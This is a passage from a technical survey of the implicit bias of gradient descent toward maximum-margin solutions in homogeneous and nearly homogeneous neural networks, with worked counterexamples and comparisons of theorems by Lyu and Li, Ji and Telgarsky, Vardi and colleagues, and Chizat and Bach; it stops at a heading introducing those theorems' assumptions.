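Consider the network v max(0, u·x), which has one hidden unit, and let (1, 2) and (1, −1) both be positive examples. We make both positive because we cannot fold a negative label into the input of a ReLU network. At u = (1, 0) and v = 1, both margins equal 1, and their gradients with respect to θ = (u, v) are (1, 2, 1) and (1, −1, 1). One third of the first plus two thirds of the second is (1, 0, 1), which equals θ. These weights, λ = (1/3, 2/3), are also the dual weights of the linear problem on the same two points.

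During training, the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose we rescale the weights so that the smallest margin is 1. The velocity ∇S is a nonnegative combination of the gradients ∇m_i, so the equation for θ is nearly satisfied when the weights and the velocity point in nearly the same direction. The condition λ_i (m_i − 1) = 0 holds approximately because examples with larger margins contribute exponentially less to the gradient. If an example's raw margin exceeds the smallest by k, its coefficient in the gradient is exp(−k) times that of the smallest-margin example, and k exp(−k) is never more than 1/e. Rescaling divides the excess k by the smallest raw margin, which grows roughly like log(1/loss), so the violation shrinks roughly like 1/log(1/loss).

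It remains to show that the angle φ between the weights and their velocity becomes small. Ji's proof discards the part of the velocity that is perpendicular to θ. Keeping it gives the inequality behind the original proof:

d log γ̃ ≥ L tan²φ · d log ‖θ‖

The smoothed margin cannot exceed the largest normalized margin, so log γ̃ can increase by only a finite amount. But log ‖θ‖ grows without bound, so φ must be small much of the time. More precisely, whenever log ‖θ‖ increases by Δ, at some point during that increase tan²φ is at most 1/(LΔ) times the increase in log γ̃ over the same period.

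A limit direction is one that θ/‖θ‖ approaches repeatedly as training continues. The direction of the weights changes by at most a constant times the change in log ‖θ‖, so once it is close to a limit direction, it stays close while log ‖θ‖ grows a little. Late in training, γ̃ has almost stopped increasing, so even a short stretch of this growth contains a moment when the angle is tiny. After rescaling, the weights at these moments form a sequence of approximate KKT points that converges to the limit direction. A 2013 theorem by Joydeep Dutta and colleagues then implies that the limit is an exact KKT point. The theorem needs a regularity condition on the constraints, which holds because lengthening θ increases every positive margin.

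Lyu and Li also bound how long this takes. Under their bound, log ‖θ‖ may have to increase by order 1/ε² before the error in the equation for θ falls to ε. Because ‖θ‖^L grows only like log t, the guaranteed training time is doubly exponential in 1/ε². The bound can be very loose. In the one-unit example, the weights reach an angle of 5.4 degrees after tripling in length, but the bound guarantees that angle only after they have become more than 10¹⁸ times as long.

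A limit direction also solves an ordinary support vector machine problem, in which the features of input x are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken at the limit direction. If θ is a KKT point, then θ/L satisfies the KKT conditions of this linear problem, where they are sufficient for a maximum. For the two points above, the features are (1, 2, 1) and (1, −1, 1), and the solution is (½, 0, ½). The limit therefore has the largest margin of any linear classifier on these features. It need not have the largest margin among all settings of the network's weights, because the features depend on the weights and a different setting could produce features that allow a larger margin.

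### How fast the loss falls and the weights grow

The monotone margin leads to tight rates. Up to constant factors, gradient flow gives

loss ≈ 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)), ‖θ‖ ≈ (log t)^(1/L)

For L = 1 these are the rates 1/t and log t from the linear case. A two-layer ReLU network has L = 2, so its loss falls like 1/(t log t) and its weights grow like √(log t). As networks get deeper, the loss rate approaches 1/(t log² t). For gradient descent, t is the sum of the step sizes.

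To see where the formula comes from, note that γ̃ stays between a positive constant and the largest possible margin, so ‖θ‖^L is proportional to log(1/loss). The gradients of the margins have a size of order ‖θ‖^(L−1), and the gradient of the loss is of order loss × ‖θ‖^(L−1). Under gradient flow, the loss decreases at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, so

−d(loss)/dt ≈ loss² · (log(1/loss))^(2−2/L)

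Solving this equation gives the rates above. The raw margins grow like log t for every L, but a deeper network reaches them with a smaller norm. These results bound the gap between the smoothed and normalized margins by a multiple of (log n)/log t, but not how fast either margin approaches its limit.

### A parallel result with stronger assumptions

Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*, independently proved convergence to a KKT point for gradient descent on smooth homogeneous models. According to Lyu and Li, who compare the two theorems, the earlier one assumes much of what theirs proves:

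| | Nacson and colleagues | Lyu and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Converges to zero | Below a threshold at one time |
| Direction of the weights | Converges | No assumption; the result covers every limit direction |
| Relative sizes of the examples' losses | Converge | No assumption |
| Gradients of the tight constraints | Linearly independent | No assumption |
| Networks with kinks | Not covered | Covered for gradient flow |

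The linear independence condition excludes many datasets. It fails, for instance, when more training examples share the smallest margin than the network has weights.

Nacson and colleagues also study the minimizers of a network's loss as a limit ρ on the length of the weights grows. They call this regularization path the constrained path. The loss determines the smallest margin to within log n, so the smallest margin on the path is always within log n of the largest possible at that length. Dividing by ρ^L makes this gap vanish as ρ grows, so for homogeneous networks the normalized margin on the path approaches its global maximum. If several directions tie for that maximum, the path approaches those that also maximize the second-smallest margin, then the third-smallest, and so on. Nacson and colleagues call these lexicographic max-margin solutions.

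For linear classifiers, gradient descent and the constrained path converge to the same direction. For networks, the constrained path solves a global optimization problem at each length, while gradient descent only takes local steps. If gradient descent falls short of the maximum margin, the cause is therefore its local search, not the loss.

### The Mexican hat

Every limit direction is a KKT point, but there might be more than one limit direction. The direction of the weights could keep changing forever, moving among KKT points with equal margins. Lyu and Li constructed a model in which this happens, starting from the "Mexican hat", a function that Pierre-Antoine Absil, Robert Mahony and Benjamin Andrews described in 2005. It is a smooth function f on the plane whose surface slopes down from the center to a flat brim at radius 1. A groove runs down the slope and winds around the center infinitely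 many times as it approaches the brim. At radius r, the groove is at angle 1/(1 − r²) radians.

To get a homogeneous model with three weights, they define the margin of every training example as

‖θ‖^L (1 − f(θ1/‖θ‖, θ2/‖θ‖))

If the direction of the weights starts in the groove, it stays there. The angle goes to infinity as r approaches 1, and is about 50 radians (8 turns) at r = 0.99 and about 500 radians (80 turns) at r = 0.999. The limit directions form an entire circle, the equator of the unit sphere.

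Every direction on the circle has the largest possible normalized margin, because f is never negative and is zero on the brim. The trajectory can therefore fail to settle on a direction even though the margin is maximized. Lyu and Li's equations imply that the angle of the spiral grows like log log log t, which is too slow for any simulation to reveal. The example nonetheless proves that homogeneity does not guarantee convergence in direction, even when the function has derivatives of every order.

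### Why the direction of an ordinary network converges

*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) ruled out such spirals by also assuming that the network is definable in an o-minimal structure, a notion from logic and geometry. Ordinary homogeneous networks satisfy this assumption.

An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets in every finite dimension. It contains every set described by polynomial equations and is closed under unions, intersections, complements, products and projections. On the line, it contains only finite unions of points and open intervals. A function is definable if its graph belongs to the collection. The sine function on the whole line is not definable, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points. The Mexican hat is not definable either, because a ray from the center crosses the groove infinitely often.

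In 1996, Alex Wilkie proved that polynomials and the exponential function are both definable in a single o-minimal structure. Sums, products, compositions, maxima and inverses of definable functions are also definable, so the structure includes linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers, as well as the logistic and cross-entropy losses. Skip connections and biases are also definable, although they can break homogeneity.

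The proof shows that the path of θ/‖θ‖ on the unit sphere has finite length. A path of finite length cannot circle forever, so it must converge. The main tool is a Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality, which limits how flat a function can be near its minimum. In its basic form, for a definable function f that is positive and close to zero,

Ψ′(f(x)) · ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ 1

Here Ψ is an increasing function with Ψ(0) = 0, called a desingularizing function. For f(x) = x², we can take Ψ(s) = √s, since then Ψ(f(x)) = |x|, whose slope has absolute value 1. In general, Ψ rescales height so that the slope is at least 1 everywhere. A path that goes straight downhill is then no longer than its drop in rescaled height.

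For a network, the height is a − γ̃, where a is the limit of the smoothed margin. Let ζ be the length of the path that θ/‖θ‖ has traced so far. Ji and Telgarsky show that, late in training,

dζ/dt ≤ −c · dΨ(a − γ̃)/dt

for some constant c. Adding this up from a late time t1 onward bounds the remaining length of the path by cΨ(a − γ̃(t1)), which is finite.

Existing inequalities did not apply directly. Mathematicians had proved related results on Thom's gradient conjecture, which concerns whether gradient paths approach their limits from a definite direction. But those results require either analytic functions, which excludes ReLU, or structures in which functions grow at most polynomially, which excludes the exponential loss. The weights here also go to infinity. Ji and Telgarsky therefore prove new versions of the inequality in which the gradient is multiplied by a power of ‖θ‖.

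They need two versions of the inequality because gradient flow follows the gradient of the loss, not that of γ̃. When the gradient of γ̃ is mostly perpendicular to θ, changing the direction of the weights raises the margin efficiently, and an inequality with one factor of ‖θ‖ is enough. Otherwise the weights move almost straight outward, and their direction changes so little that the gain in margin per unit of ζ has an extra factor of order ‖θ‖^(L/3), which makes up for a weaker inequality.

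The theorem has no condition on the network's width or starting weights, apart from the threshold on the loss. Because the direction converges, the normalized margin of every training example also converges, and the network's predictions stabilize even though its weights keep growing. The proof covers gradient flow for binary classification and gives no rate of convergence.

### Alignment of the gradient with the weights

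The argument for KKT points shows that the weights and their velocity are nearly parallel at certain moments, but the angle between them could grow again between those moments. Ji and Telgarsky prove that the angle converges to zero if the gradients of the margins are locally Lipschitz. This property, called alignment, means that the negative gradient of the loss and the weights converge to the same direction. This result requires smoother networks than directional convergence does, so it covers units that compute max(0, u·x)² but not ordinary ReLUs.

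Alignment does not follow from convergence to KKT points. As training proceeds, S approaches the smallest margin, which has a kink wherever two examples tie. The gradient can change abruptly near a kink, even if the weights barely move. To exclude this, the proof follows the quantity

J = ‖∇S(θ)‖²/‖θ‖^(2L−2)

By Euler's theorem, as before, the component of ∇S/‖θ‖^(L−1) along the weights converges to aL. If φ is the angle between the weights and ∇S, J is therefore close to (aL)²/cos²φ, so φ can grow only if J increases. The proof shows that the total change in J from time t onward goes to zero as t grows. Since φ is very small at some late times, it must stay small afterward.

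The alignment result does not need definability if the margins are twice continuously differentiable. On the homogeneous Mexican hat, the weights never converge in direction, but the angle between them and the gradient still goes to zero. Combined with directional convergence, alignment gives global margin guarantees for some special architectures, including deep linear networks.

### Biases, skip connections and other departures from homogeneity

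All these theorems require exact homogeneity. Lyu and Li left networks with biases as an open problem, although the margin also kept rising when they trained one.

Nacson and colleagues examined sums of homogeneous networks with different degrees. Along the constrained path, the shallowest network drops out of the sum if the others can fit the data without it, because deeper networks can produce a large margin with a smaller norm. A network of degree L needs weights with a norm of order M^(1/L) to produce a margin of M. For M = 10,000, that is on the order of 10,000 for a linear classifier but 100 for a two-layer network. The same effect can remove the penalty on the intercept in a linear classifier. If we write the intercept as a product of two weights, its share of the norm vanishes as the margins grow, and the limit is the standard support vector machine. These results describe minimizers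 under a norm limit, not gradient descent.

In 2023, Daniel Kunin and colleagues extended the theory of gradient flow to quasi-homogeneous networks, in which different weights may scale by different powers. For example, in a two-layer ReLU network with a bias b added at the output, doubling the layer weights and quadrupling b quadruples the output. They found that gradient flow in these networks favors an asymmetric norm, which counts only some of the weights. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* notes that this approach does not cover many common non-homogeneous activation functions.

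That paper, by Yuhang Cai, Kangjie Zhou and colleagues, instead allows the scaling rule to fail by a limited amount. A network is nearly homogeneous of degree M if the error in Euler's theorem, |θ·∇Φ − MΦ|, grows at most like ‖θ‖^(M−1), one power lower than the output's maximum growth. The definition also limits the growth of the output and its gradient. It covers networks with skip connections and allows many activation functions that resemble ReLU for large inputs.

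The two-layer network with an output bias shows how the correction works. Its degree is 2, and the error in Euler's theorem is |b − 2b| = |b|, which is at most ‖θ‖. The corrected margin is

(S(θ) − ‖θ‖)/‖θ‖²

Let r be the component of ∇S along the weights, so that ‖θ‖ grows at rate r in rescaled time. Allowing for the error, Euler's theorem now gives r ≥ 2S/‖θ‖ − 1. The numerator grows at a rate of at least r² − r, and therefore

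r² − r = r(r − 1) ≥ 2r (S − ‖θ‖)/‖θ‖

Its proportional growth rate is at least 2r/‖θ‖, the same as that of ‖θ‖². The corrected margin never falls, provided that S starts larger than ‖θ‖. If the weights start with length 10, for example, the total exponential loss must start below exp(−10), or about 0.000045, whereas exact homogeneity would require only a starting loss below 1.

In general, once the loss is low enough for the correction term, the paper proves the same rates for the loss and the norm as in the homogeneous case, with M in place of L. The direction converges to one that satisfies the KKT conditions of a margin problem for a simplified network, defined as the limit of Φ(cθ; x)/c^M as c grows. In the example, this limit removes the output bias. It also removes a skip connection that contributes only lower-degree terms. The corrected margin approaches the normalized margin more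 slowly than in the homogeneous case, with a relative error of order (log t)^(−1/M).

If a network's output is a sum of homogeneous parts, the condition on the loss also requires the part of the highest degree to classify every training example correctly without the shallower parts. In the example, every margin is at least S, which exceeds ‖θ‖ and hence |b|, so removing the bias cannot change the sign of any margin. The paper shows that other nearly homogeneous networks can satisfy the condition if they can separate the data, and that gradient flow reaches it from zero weights in one two-layer network with skip connections. Under further technical conditions, the results also hold for gradient descent with arbitrarily large steps.

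## When a stationary point is a maximum of the margin and when it is not

A KKT point of the hard-margin problem is a global optimum for a linear classifier, but for a neural network it may not even be a local one. For a KKT point w and any v that satisfies the constraints, the short proof for linear classifiers expands w·v as Σ α_i (z_i·v), where every z_i·v is at least 1. For a network, the same expansion gives

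θ·θ′ = Σ_i λ_i ∇m_i(θ)·θ′

The gradients ∇m_i(θ) describe how the margins change near θ. If θ′ is far away, ∇m_i(θ)·θ′ can be less than 1 even though every margin of θ′ is at least 1, so the proof fails.

In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) liken convergence to a KKT point to convergence to a point of zero gradient in an unconstrained problem. Such a point need not be a minimum. The usual way to prove local optimality is to check second-order conditions on the curvature, but nobody knew when these hold, even for linear networks, so they examined the limit of gradient flow one architecture at a time.

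### Fully connected linear networks

A linear network multiplies its input by successive weight matrices, with no ReLUs in between. It computes β·x, where the predictor β is the product of the matrices. The hard-margin problem over the matrices is still nonconvex. For example, with two layers of one weight each and a single data point at x = 1, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a margin of 1, but their midpoint (0, 0) gives a margin of 0.

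Despite this, Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient flow on a fully connected linear network of any depth converges in direction to a global optimum, provided that the training loss at some point falls below the usual threshold. The proof builds on a description of the limit by Ji and Telgarsky. Each weight matrix, divided by its norm, converges to a rank-one matrix, which responds to a single input direction and produces a single output direction. The layers are aligned, so the output direction of each layer is the input direction of the next, and the first layer responds to the max-margin direction of the linear problem. The layers also become balanced, as in the one-unit ReLU network: the ratios of their norms approach 1. (The norm of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

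To see why this limit is optimal, let ŵ be the solution of the linear hard-margin problem, and let C be the common norm of the L layers after rescaling the smallest margin to 1. Because the layers are aligned, ‖ŵ‖ = C^L. Any other weights that satisfy the constraints compute a predictor with norm at least ‖ŵ‖. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, so the layer norms of these other weights multiply to at least C^L. For a given product, the sum of squares is smallest when all the factors are equal, so the squared norm of these weights is at least LC², the squared norm of the rescaled limit.

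Suppose ‖ŵ‖ = 4 and the network has two layers. Layers of norm 2 and 2 have a total squared norm of 8, while layers of norm 1 and 4 can compute the same predictor with a total of 17. Both settings have the largest margin in function space, where only β matters, but only the balanced one has the largest margin in parameter space. Ji and Telgarsky had already proved that β converges to the max-margin direction, and by the new theorem the weights are also optimal in parameter space.

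### Diagonal and convolutional linear networks

The architecture determines which margin the best weights maximize in function space. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) compared three kinds of linear network that can each compute every linear predictor. For each kind, they found the smallest squared norm of any weights that compute a given predictor β.

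In a diagonal network, each hidden unit connects only to the unit in the same position in the next layer, so each coordinate β_j is a product of L weights. The cheapest choice makes them all |β_j|^(1/L) in absolute value, for a total squared norm of

L Σ_j |β_j|^(2/L)

With two layers, this is twice the sum of the absolute values of β, a penalty that favors predictors with many zeros. With more layers, the penalty favors zeros more strongly. A convolutional network whose filters are as wide as the input has the same penalty on the Fourier coefficients of β, because the Fourier transform turns convolution into coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. For a fully connected network, the minimum is L‖β‖^(2/L), which increases with the Euclidean length of β at every depth.

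The three networks can disagree on a single example. For z1 = (1, 2) and two layers, the best predictors are:

| Network | Quantity to minimize | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Euclidean length | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Diagonal | Sum of absolute values | (0, 0.5) |
| Convolutional | Sum of absolute Fourier coefficients | (0.33, 0.33) |

All three predictors have a margin of 1 on z1. If z2 = (1, −1) is also in the training set, the constraints force the predictor's first coordinate to be at least 1, and all three networks give the predictor (1, 0).

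Gunasekar and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to the best predictor for fully connected networks and for two-layer convolutional ones. They assumed that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and the gradient with respect to β converge in direction. For deeper convolutional networks, whose penalty is nonconvex, they proved only that the limit is a stationary point. In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) replaced the assumption about the loss with a condition on the starting weights that can be checked before training, but they still assumed that the gradient with respect to β converges in direction.

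These theorems work directly in function space because a stationary point of the problem over the weights may have no special significance in the problem over β, even though the two have the same global solutions. Gunasekar and colleagues, who pointed this out, suspected that a stronger result might hold over the weights, with gradient descent reaching a higher-order stationary point or even a local minimum.

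### A diagonal network that never uses its better input

Vardi and colleagues show that gradient flow can fail to reach a local minimum in a two-layer diagonal network trained on the single example (1, 2). Both layers start at (1, 0). The gradient of each layer's second weight is proportional to the other layer's second weight, which is zero, so both stay at zero. The first weights grow, and rescaling the limit to margin 1 gives (1, 0) in both layers, with a squared norm of 2.

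This limit is a KKT point but not a local optimum, because for any small ε > 0, changing both layers to (√(1 − ε), √(ε/2)) keeps the margin at 1 and reduces the squared norm to 2 − ε. The best weights are (0, √0.5) in both layers, with a squared norm of 1. Gradient flow therefore reaches half the largest normalized margin.

The counterexample starts from an exceptional point, where two weights are exactly zero. Yun and colleagues prove that two-layer linear networks trained on a single example converge to the global optimum under a condition that excludes this start. In a diagonal network, the condition is that every weight in the first layer starts with a larger absolute value than its partner in the second. This holds with probability 1 if the second layer starts at zero and the first is drawn at random. The counterexample therefore leaves open whether what Gunasekar and colleagues suspected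 is true for typical starts.

An initialization near the exceptional one can still behave badly for any realistic training time. Suppose one of the two zeros is 0.1 instead. In a suitably rescaled time s, the first weights grow like exp(s) and the second weights like 0.05 exp(2s), so the second weights eventually become larger, but only after exp(s) = 20. By then the raw margin is about 1,200 and the exponential loss is exp(−1,200), far below what ordinary computer arithmetic can represent.

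### A ReLU network that loses a neuron

With ReLUs, even a fully connected network can end at a KKT point that is not a local optimum, and this does not require an exceptional start. Vardi and colleagues use two positive examples, x1 = (1, ¼) and x2 = (−1, ¼), and two hidden neurons:

Φ(θ; x) = v1 max(0, w1·x) + v2 max(0, w2·x)

Suppose w1 starts with a positive inner product with both inputs, w2 starts with a negative inner product with both, and v1 is positive. The second neuron outputs zero on both inputs, so w2 and v2 receive no gradient and never change.

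The first neuron has to classify both examples alone. If w1 leans toward x1, that example has the larger margin and the weaker pull, so x2 pulls w1 back toward the vertical. The horizontal part of w1 stays bounded while the vertical part and v1 grow without limit. Relative to the growing weights, the second neuron shrinks to nothing. After rescaling to margin 1, the limit is

w1 = (0, 2), v1 = 2, w2 = (0, 0), v2 = 0

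with a squared norm of 8. For small ε > 0, the following nearby weights also have a margin of 1 on both examples:

w1 = (ε/2, 2 − 2ε), v1 = 2, w2 = (−√(2ε), 0), v2 = √(2ε)

Shortening the vertical part of w1 reduces the squared norm by about 8ε and lowers both outputs by ε. The tilt of ε/2 restores the output on x1 but doubles the shortfall on x2 to 2ε. Making up this shortfall with the second neuron adds 4ε to the squared norm. The squared norm still falls by about 4ε overall, so the limit is not a local optimum.

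The best weights use a separate neuron for each example, pointing in the direction of that example, and have a squared norm of about 3.9. Gradient flow therefore reaches slightly less than half of the largest normalized margin. This fraction can be arbitrarily small. Replacing ¼ with 0.01 makes the two inputs almost opposite, and a single neuron then needs a squared norm of 200, while two neurons would need about 4.

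Standard random initialization satisfies the conditions on the starting weights with positive but low probability, and small changes to the inputs do not affect the result. If the weights are independent Gaussians, w1 and w2 must fall in two opposite cones, each 28 degrees wide, and v1 must be positive. This happens in about 0.6% of runs, counting both ways to assign the neurons. With inputs at height 0.01, where the loss of margin is larger, the cones are only about 1.1 degrees wide, and the probability falls to about one in 100,000.

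### What nonzero weights and nonzero inputs restore

In both counterexamples, a hidden neuron has zero weights in the limit. Vardi and colleagues note that trained networks often have no such neurons, and they ask what can be guaranteed in that case. They also consider the stronger condition that every hidden neuron receives a nonzero input on every training example in the limit. In the table, "none" means that the limit can fail to be even a local optimum.

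| Layers | Connections | Condition on the limit | Linear network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Full | No condition | Global optimum | None |
| 2 | Sparse | No condition | None | None |
| 2 | Full or sparse | Nonzero weights into every hidden neuron | Global optimum | None |
| 2 | Full or sparse | Nonzero input to every hidden neuron | Global optimum | Local optimum |
| 2 | Shared weights | Nonzero input to every hidden neuron | None | None |
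| 3 or more | Sparse | Nonzero input to every hidden neuron | None | None |

The positive results for two layers come from rewriting the problem. If hidden neuron j has incoming weights w_j and outgoing weight v_j, let u_j = v_j w_j. The output of a linear network is linear in the vectors u_j, and the smallest squared norm that produces a given u_j is 2‖u_j‖. The hard-margin problem then becomes

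minimize Σ_j ‖u_j‖ subject to every margin being at least 1

This problem is convex, so its KKT points are global optima. A KKT point of the original problem is also a KKT point of this one if no u_j is zero.

At u_j = 0, the original conditions are too weak. They hold automatically for a neuron whose weights are all zero, because its gradients vanish too. The convex problem also requires that making those weights nonzero would not improve the objective. In the diagonal example, the single data point has dual weight 1 and second coordinate 2. The second neuron can stay at zero only if the product of these two numbers is at most 1, but it is 2.

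For ReLU networks, nonzero weights do not guarantee that a stationary point is even a local maximum of the margin. Vardi and colleagues take four positive examples at (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and four neurons, each pointing at a different example. Gradient flow preserves this arrangement. In the limit, each neuron's input on the two neighboring examples is zero, which is where the ReLU has its kink. Rotating all four neurons slightly in the same direction makes each of them active on one neighbor, while its output on the other stays zero. With this extra output, all the neurons can be shorter and still achieve the same margin.

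If every neuron's input is nonzero on every example, small changes to the weights cannot switch any neuron on or off, so near the limit the network behaves like a linear one with a fixed pattern of active neurons. The convex argument applies within this neighborhood and proves that the limit is a local optimum. A different pattern may still allow a larger margin. If we add a third positive example at (0, −1) to the two-neuron network's training data, gradient flow can end with one neuron pointing up and the other down. All the neurons' inputs are nonzero and the squared norm is 10, but other weights achieve the same margin with a squared norm of about 5.1.

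The rewriting fails under weight sharing because several neurons have the same incoming weights, so the vectors u_j can no longer vary independently. The counterexample is a convolutional network that applies one filter to two patches of a single input, (4, 0.71) and (−4, 0.71). With equal output weights and a filter that starts at (0, 1), the large first coordinates of the patches cancel in the gradient, and the filter's first coordinate stays at zero. In the linear version, the limit has a squared norm of 2, compared with about 0.35 for the best weights.

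With three or more layers, the norm penalty itself can keep a stationary point from being a maximum of the margin. Consider a diagonal network trained on the example (1, 1), with all weights starting at 1. By symmetry, the two coordinates of β stay equal. With two layers, every way of dividing a total of 1 between two nonnegative coordinates requires the same squared norm of the weights. With three layers, the required squared norm is 3(β1^(2/3) + β2^(2/3)), which is about 3.8 for an equal split and 3 if one coordinate is zero. Moving away from the equal split in either direction reduces the norm.

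A weaker guarantee holds for linear networks of any depth, including those with shared weights. Each layer is globally optimal when the others are fixed, because the margins are linear in any single layer. Any improvement must therefore change at least two layers at once, as in the diagonal network with two zeros. For ReLU networks even this guarantee can fail. In the four-neuron example, rotating the first layer alone gives an improvement. With nonzero inputs, each layer is again locally optimal when the others are fixed.

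### How much depends on the starting weights

Vardi and colleagues prove that a random start has a positive probability of reaching a limit that does not maximize the margin only for the ReLU network that loses a neuron. Most of their other negative results use a chosen start and leave open how likely a random start is to reach the same kind of limit. The diagonal example needs exact zeros, and the convolutional, four-neuron and three-layer examples start from exact symmetry. Yun and colleagues' theorem for a single training example also covers the linear version of the convolutional network, but its condition excludes the symmetric start.

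Limits that are locally but not globally optimal are easier to reach. In the ReLU example with three inputs, one neuron handles the upper two and the other handles the lower one. Slightly tilting the neurons' initial directions does not change this division, so the limit is the same.

Deep diagonal networks also have such limits. Suppose a three-layer network trains on the input (1, 2), and all layers start with the same weights p = (1, 0.25). In rescaled time, each weight grows at a rate of x_j p_j², so the coordinate with the larger starting value of x_j p_j diverges first. These values are 1 and 0.5, so the limit uses only the first coordinate. Its squared norm is 3, while using only the second coordinate would give the same margin with a squared norm of about 1.9. A small change to the starting weights does not change which coordinate diverges first. With two layers, each weight grows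 exponentially at a rate that depends only on its input, so the coordinate with the larger input eventually dominates from almost any start.

### Working with KKT points that may not be optimal

Some later papers add assumptions that guarantee a global maximum. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021) does so for networks of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small positive constant instead of replacing them with zero. The theorem requires small starting weights and symmetric, linearly separable data. It holds even though KKT points with smaller margins exist for such data.

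Other papers derive results from the KKT conditions alone, so the results hold whether or not the limit is optimal. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) does this for networks that fit noisy training data. Vardi and colleagues list three earlier examples from 2022: a bound on the test error of two-layer ReLU networks with a single input, a proof that gradient flow can favor networks whose classifications can be flipped by small changes to the input, and a method for reconstructing training examples from a trained network's weights.

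For general homogeneous networks, theorems about other training methods also guarantee only a KKT point. *Flavors of Margin* (2024), which extends Lyu and Li's result to a family of such methods, suggests that the KKT conditions may be the best available description of optimality in a nonconvex problem. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) and *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) also state their guarantees in terms of KKT points.

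## Two-layer networks proved to reach the largest possible margin

The ReLU network that lost a neuron reached less than half of the largest margin because its one working neuron had to fit two nearly opposite examples. A network with working neurons in every direction would not have this problem. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, study such networks in the limit of infinitely many hidden neurons. They prove that if training converges, it reaches the largest normalized margin that a two-layer network of any width can achieve on the data.

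### A network as a distribution of neurons

Let w_j = (u_j, v_j) hold the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden neuron j, which contributes φ(w_j; x) = v_j max(0, u_j·x) to the output. This contribution has degree 2, so it equals ‖w_j‖² times that of the unit neuron ω_j = w_j/‖w_j‖, which gives

yΦ(θ; x)/‖θ‖² = Σ_j s_j yφ(ω_j; x), with s_j = ‖w_j‖²/‖θ‖²

The shares s_j are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the network's normalized margin on an example is a weighted average of the margins that single unit neurons would have. The margin depends on how the total squared length is distributed over the sphere of unit neurons, not on the number of neurons. This distribution is concentrated on finitely many points in a finite network but can be continuous in an infinitely wide one.

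The output is linear in this distribution, ν, although it is not linear in the weights. Finding the distribution with the largest margin,

γ₁ = max_ν min_i y_i ∫ φ(ω; x_i) dν(ω)

is therefore a convex problem, and any local maximum is global.

The same idea gives a norm on functions, called the variation norm, which is the smallest total squared length of any set of neurons, finite or infinite, that computes the function. For ReLU networks, this is twice the smallest sum of |v_j|‖u_j‖. The number γ₁ is the largest margin among functions of variation norm at most 1, so the maximum margin is the same in parameter space and function space.

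### Neurons that grow according to a score

During training, the neurons affect one another only through the example weights q_i. Define the score of a unit neuron as its average margin under these weights:

J(ω) = Σ_i q_i y_i φ(ω; x_i)

In rescaled time τ, gradient flow turns each neuron in the direction that raises its score fastest. Since φ has degree 2, Euler's theorem also gives

d‖w_j‖²/dτ = 4J(ω_j)‖w_j‖²

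A neuron with a higher score therefore grows exponentially faster.

For a distribution of neurons, this process is a Wasserstein gradient flow. That means it is steepest ascent, with the distance between two distributions measured as the root-mean-square distance that neurons must move to turn one into the other. Chizat and Bach average the neurons' outputs instead of adding them, so that the network's output stays finite as the width grows. They show that wide networks then follow the infinite-width flow closely over any fixed period of training.

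The two positive examples x1 = (1, ¼) and x2 = (−1, ¼), on which the ReLU network lost a neuron, show how the scores work. By symmetry q = (½, ½), and unit neurons with equally long incoming and outgoing weights have these scores:

| Direction of incoming weights | Output on x1 | Output on x2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight up | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Toward x1 | 0.515 | 0 | 0.258 |
| Toward x2 | 0 | 0.515 | 0.258 |

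The bad limit uses only the upward neuron and has a normalized margin of 0.125. The best network splits its squared length equally between the other two neurons and has a normalized margin of 0.258.

Suppose the network has all three neurons, and the upward one starts with length 1 and ten times the squared length of the other two combined. All three keep their directions. The upward neuron's squared length grows like exp(0.5τ) and the others' combined squared length grows like exp(1.03τ), so the two are equal at τ ≈ 4.3, when the loss is about 0.07. If the upward neuron instead starts with a thousand times the others' combined squared length, the two still become equal, but only when the loss is about 10⁻¹¹¹. The better neurons always dominate eventually, but this can take far longer than any real training run.

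### Why stationarity becomes global

The argument is shortest for a loss that has a minimum at finite weights. The textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives a simplified version that ignores technical difficulties such as the kinks of ReLU.

The version in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* assumes that the stationary point has neurons in every direction. Because the point is stationary, the gradient of the score is zero at every neuron, so by Euler's theorem the score is zero there too. The score is therefore zero in every direction, and adding a neuron could not lower the loss to first order. Because the loss is convex in the distribution of neurons, the stationary point is a global minimum.

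Exponential-tailed losses have no such point, and the limiting distribution usually occupies only a few directions. Chizat and Bach therefore compare growth rates. At every finite time, gradient flow moves the directions continuously and reversibly, so if neurons cover the whole sphere at the start, no direction ever becomes empty. Late in training, once q has nearly settled, so has the score function. Let M be its highest value. Chizat and Bach draw a border around the directions that score close to M, chosen so that the score rises inward everywhere along it. Neurons inside the border cannot leave, and they grow at a rate close to 4M. Neurons with clearly lower scores grow more slowly, so their share goes to zero.

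So in the limit, every neuron with a positive share has the top score M. The raw margins also go to infinity, so only the examples with the smallest normalized margin keep any weight in q. These two facts make the limit a global maximum. Its smallest margin equals its average margin under q, which equals the average score of its neurons, which is M. For any other network, the smallest margin is at most the average margin under q, which is also an average of neuron scores and so cannot exceed M.

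A KKT point guarantees less because a direction without neurons may score higher than the working neurons, as two directions do in the example.

### What the theorem assumes

The full list of conditions is long:

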